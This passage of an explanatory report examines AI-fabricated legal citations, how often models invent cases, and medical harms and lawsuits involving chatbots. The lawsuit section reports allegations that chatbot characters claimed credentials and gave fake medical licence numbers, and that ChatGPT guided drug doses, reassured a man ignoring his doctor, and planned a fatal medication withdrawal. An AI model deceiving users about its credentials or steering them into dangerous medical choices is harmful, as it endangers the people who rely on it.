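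*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a British collection, has a higher share of people without lawyers. Of its 100 entries, 64 concern people representing themselves and 18 concern lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, includes suspected cases and calls his classification provisional.

Legal qualifications don't protect lawyers who fail to check. A lawyer can find out whether a case exists in a few minutes and with hardly any legal judgment, yet American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The NASA scientists who overlooked fabricated references made a similar mistake.

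The lawyers in these cases aren't all beginners. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), summarising a Guardian article, describes a barrister in a £16 million dispute between two oil companies who based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes another Guardian article, about a senior crown prosecutor who cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, so the prosecutor may not have chosen to consult a chatbot.

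Not all the invented material comes from general-purpose models. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an American federal court reviewed filings whose author had taken legal propositions from an AI tool made by Westlaw, a large legal database, without confirming them. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers named a tool, and about half of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model.

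People without lawyers have more trouble checking AI answers. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out that these people usually lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can make up a case.

### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of recorded cases depends on three other quantities:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share of them with invented material × share of those that a court notices and writes about.

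Charlotin's database counts cases with fake citations, but it can't show how common they are because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. Charlotin also says that he doesn't track fake citations beyond those cases. Without a count of AI-assisted filings by each group, the 885 and 587 cases can't show whether lawyers or people representing themselves make mistakes more often.

Courts also miss some fabricated material. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the judges asked the city's lawyer why she hadn't reported the fabrications in the other side's brief. She said she had read the brief but concentrated on the part that concerned the city.

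Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT models invent legal citations. They gave eight generations of the models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked the resulting citations, more than 8,000 in all. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or the reference led to a case with a different name. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. A GPT-4o model from mid-2024 invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones.

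A low rate per citation can still spoil many documents. If each of *n* citations has the same independent probability *p* of being an invention, the probability that a document contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A document with ten citations would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one invented citation at GPT-4o's rate, and about a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. Both figures are probably too high, because invented citations are likely to cluster in certain documents. They also apply to drafts that nobody has checked.

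People make citation errors without AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports that Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park searched millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 for invalid case citations and found no spike. About 6% of citations were defective in every period, including the years before chatbots.

That is close to GPT-5.1's rate, but the two figures measure different faults. A lawyer who mistypes a volume number may still have cited a real case that the judge can find, but an invented case supports nothing. Sobel and colleagues say it is very hard for software to distinguish the two kinds of error across so many filings. With a background error rate of 6%, a few thousand filings with invented cases would barely be noticeable.

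The number of new cases in Charlotin's database is falling. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". He may well be right, since Liu and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5.1. But the count would also fall if people checked more carefully or if judges stopped remarking on the problem. The counts for recent quarters may also rise as Charlotin finds decisions he missed.

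Software can help with the checking, though it raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and had it look for faulty citations in 1,300 short texts. It found 84.4% of them. Its F1 score, which combines that detection rate *R* with the share *P* of its warnings that were correct, was 55.0%:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Solving for *P* gives about 41%, so more than half of the warnings were false alarms. A lawyer can look up each warning, but someone without a subscription to a legal database may be unable to tell which ones matter.

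### Bromide poisoning and a missed diagnosis

Medical answers are seldom checked by an opponent, so the record of harm consists mostly of individual cases. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes one of the best documented. A 60-year-old man came to an American emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became paranoid, hallucinated and tried to leave, and doctors placed him on a psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range.

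As he recovered, the man said he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt for three months.

The blood test and the symptoms show that the man was poisoned. ChatGPT's role is known only from his account, because the doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but it is still unclear whether ChatGPT recommended bromide as food or gave a reasonable answer about chemistry that he applied to his diet. In the second case, the failure would resemble many in the British trial, where the model lacked information about what the person needed to know.

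In 2023, the American television programme *Today* reported the best-known case of a chatbot helping a patient. A boy had seen 17 doctors over three years for chronic pain. His mother typed details from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which abnormal tissue holds the spinal cord in place. A neurosurgeon then confirmed the diagnosis. Unlike the man with the bromide, the mother had scan notes to supply and a specialist to check the suggestion.

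According to the Law Gazette, one person in JUSTICE's study pasted a lawyer's email into a chatbot because of the jargon, and others used chatbots to question their lawyers' work. Some may have caught real mistakes, but questioning a lawyer's work doesn't prove that the lawyer was wrong.

The poisoning shows that such harm can occur, and the confirmed diagnosis shows that chatbots can notice what doctors miss. But both cases became known because they were extraordinary. The news will probably never cover a parent who pays for a needless scan because a chatbot suggested a rare disease her child doesn't have, or someone whom a chatbot correctly tells not to worry about a bruise.

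To learn whether the benefits outweigh the harm, researchers would have to follow many users and comparable non-users and record good and bad outcomes in both groups. Counting more cases wouldn't be enough. Charlotin's database of invented citations has the same limitation, since it doesn't include a tenant who uses a chatbot to write an accurate defence and keeps her home.

### Lawsuits over chatbots acting as professionals

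Some lawsuits now allege that chatbots have practised a profession without a licence. These suits focus on what a chatbot told its users, whereas the DoNotPay case concerned a company's advertising. The claims in a complaint are only one side's account until a court rules on them.

In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a website where people talk to invented characters, after a state task force looked for chatbots posing as licensed professionals. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes allegations that a chatbot claimed to have credentials, a licence and the ability to diagnose. Character.AI answered that its characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying" and that every chat has prominent disclaimers. Alston & Bird doubts that this defence will be enough. It also notes that users can create characters themselves, which makes it less clear how far the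 company is responsible for the characters' claims.

In an investigation by the news organisation Spotlight PA, characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). The reporter had chosen a doctor character or written a description that would produce one, so the test doesn't show how often people come across a false doctor by accident. A false licence number is also unusually easy to catch, because patients can search Pennsylvania's public register without knowing any medicine.

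A general assistant such as ChatGPT can give medical advice without posing as a doctor. The people suing OpenAI in California argue that advice amounts to practising medicine if it is personal enough. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* describes a suit by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, instructed him on doses and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor. He says he was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it.

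Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, had filed a similar suit in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT-4o diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate, wrote him a recovery plan, and convinced him that he didn't need medical care. He later suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lungs), which his doctors attributed to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice, according to the case summary in ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*.

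CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to Winters's suit by saying ChatGPT is not designed to replace a healthcare provider. This matches the company's disclaimers. But a product's intended use doesn't establish what answers a particular user received, or whether the company should have foreseen that he would rely on them.

Families have also sued OpenAI over two deaths. One suit alleges that ChatGPT recommended increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations of drugs (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). The other alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for a woman with epilepsy to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

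The insurer Nippon Life says it was harmed by legal advice that ChatGPT gave to someone else. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* describes the insurer's allegation that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to challenge a settlement she had already agreed to, and helped her file 21 motions. If that is true, she could have found every answer persuasive while Nippon Life, which took no part in the conversation, paid for the mistakes.

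Courts hearing the medical claims will have to decide what answers ChatGPT gave and what each person would have done without it. The answers should be easier to establish than they were for the doctors in the bromide case, because lawyers on both sides can demand the full conversations. It is harder to establish what someone would have done without ChatGPT, because a man who ignored his doctor after getting a reassuring answer from a chatbot might have ignored the doctor anyway.
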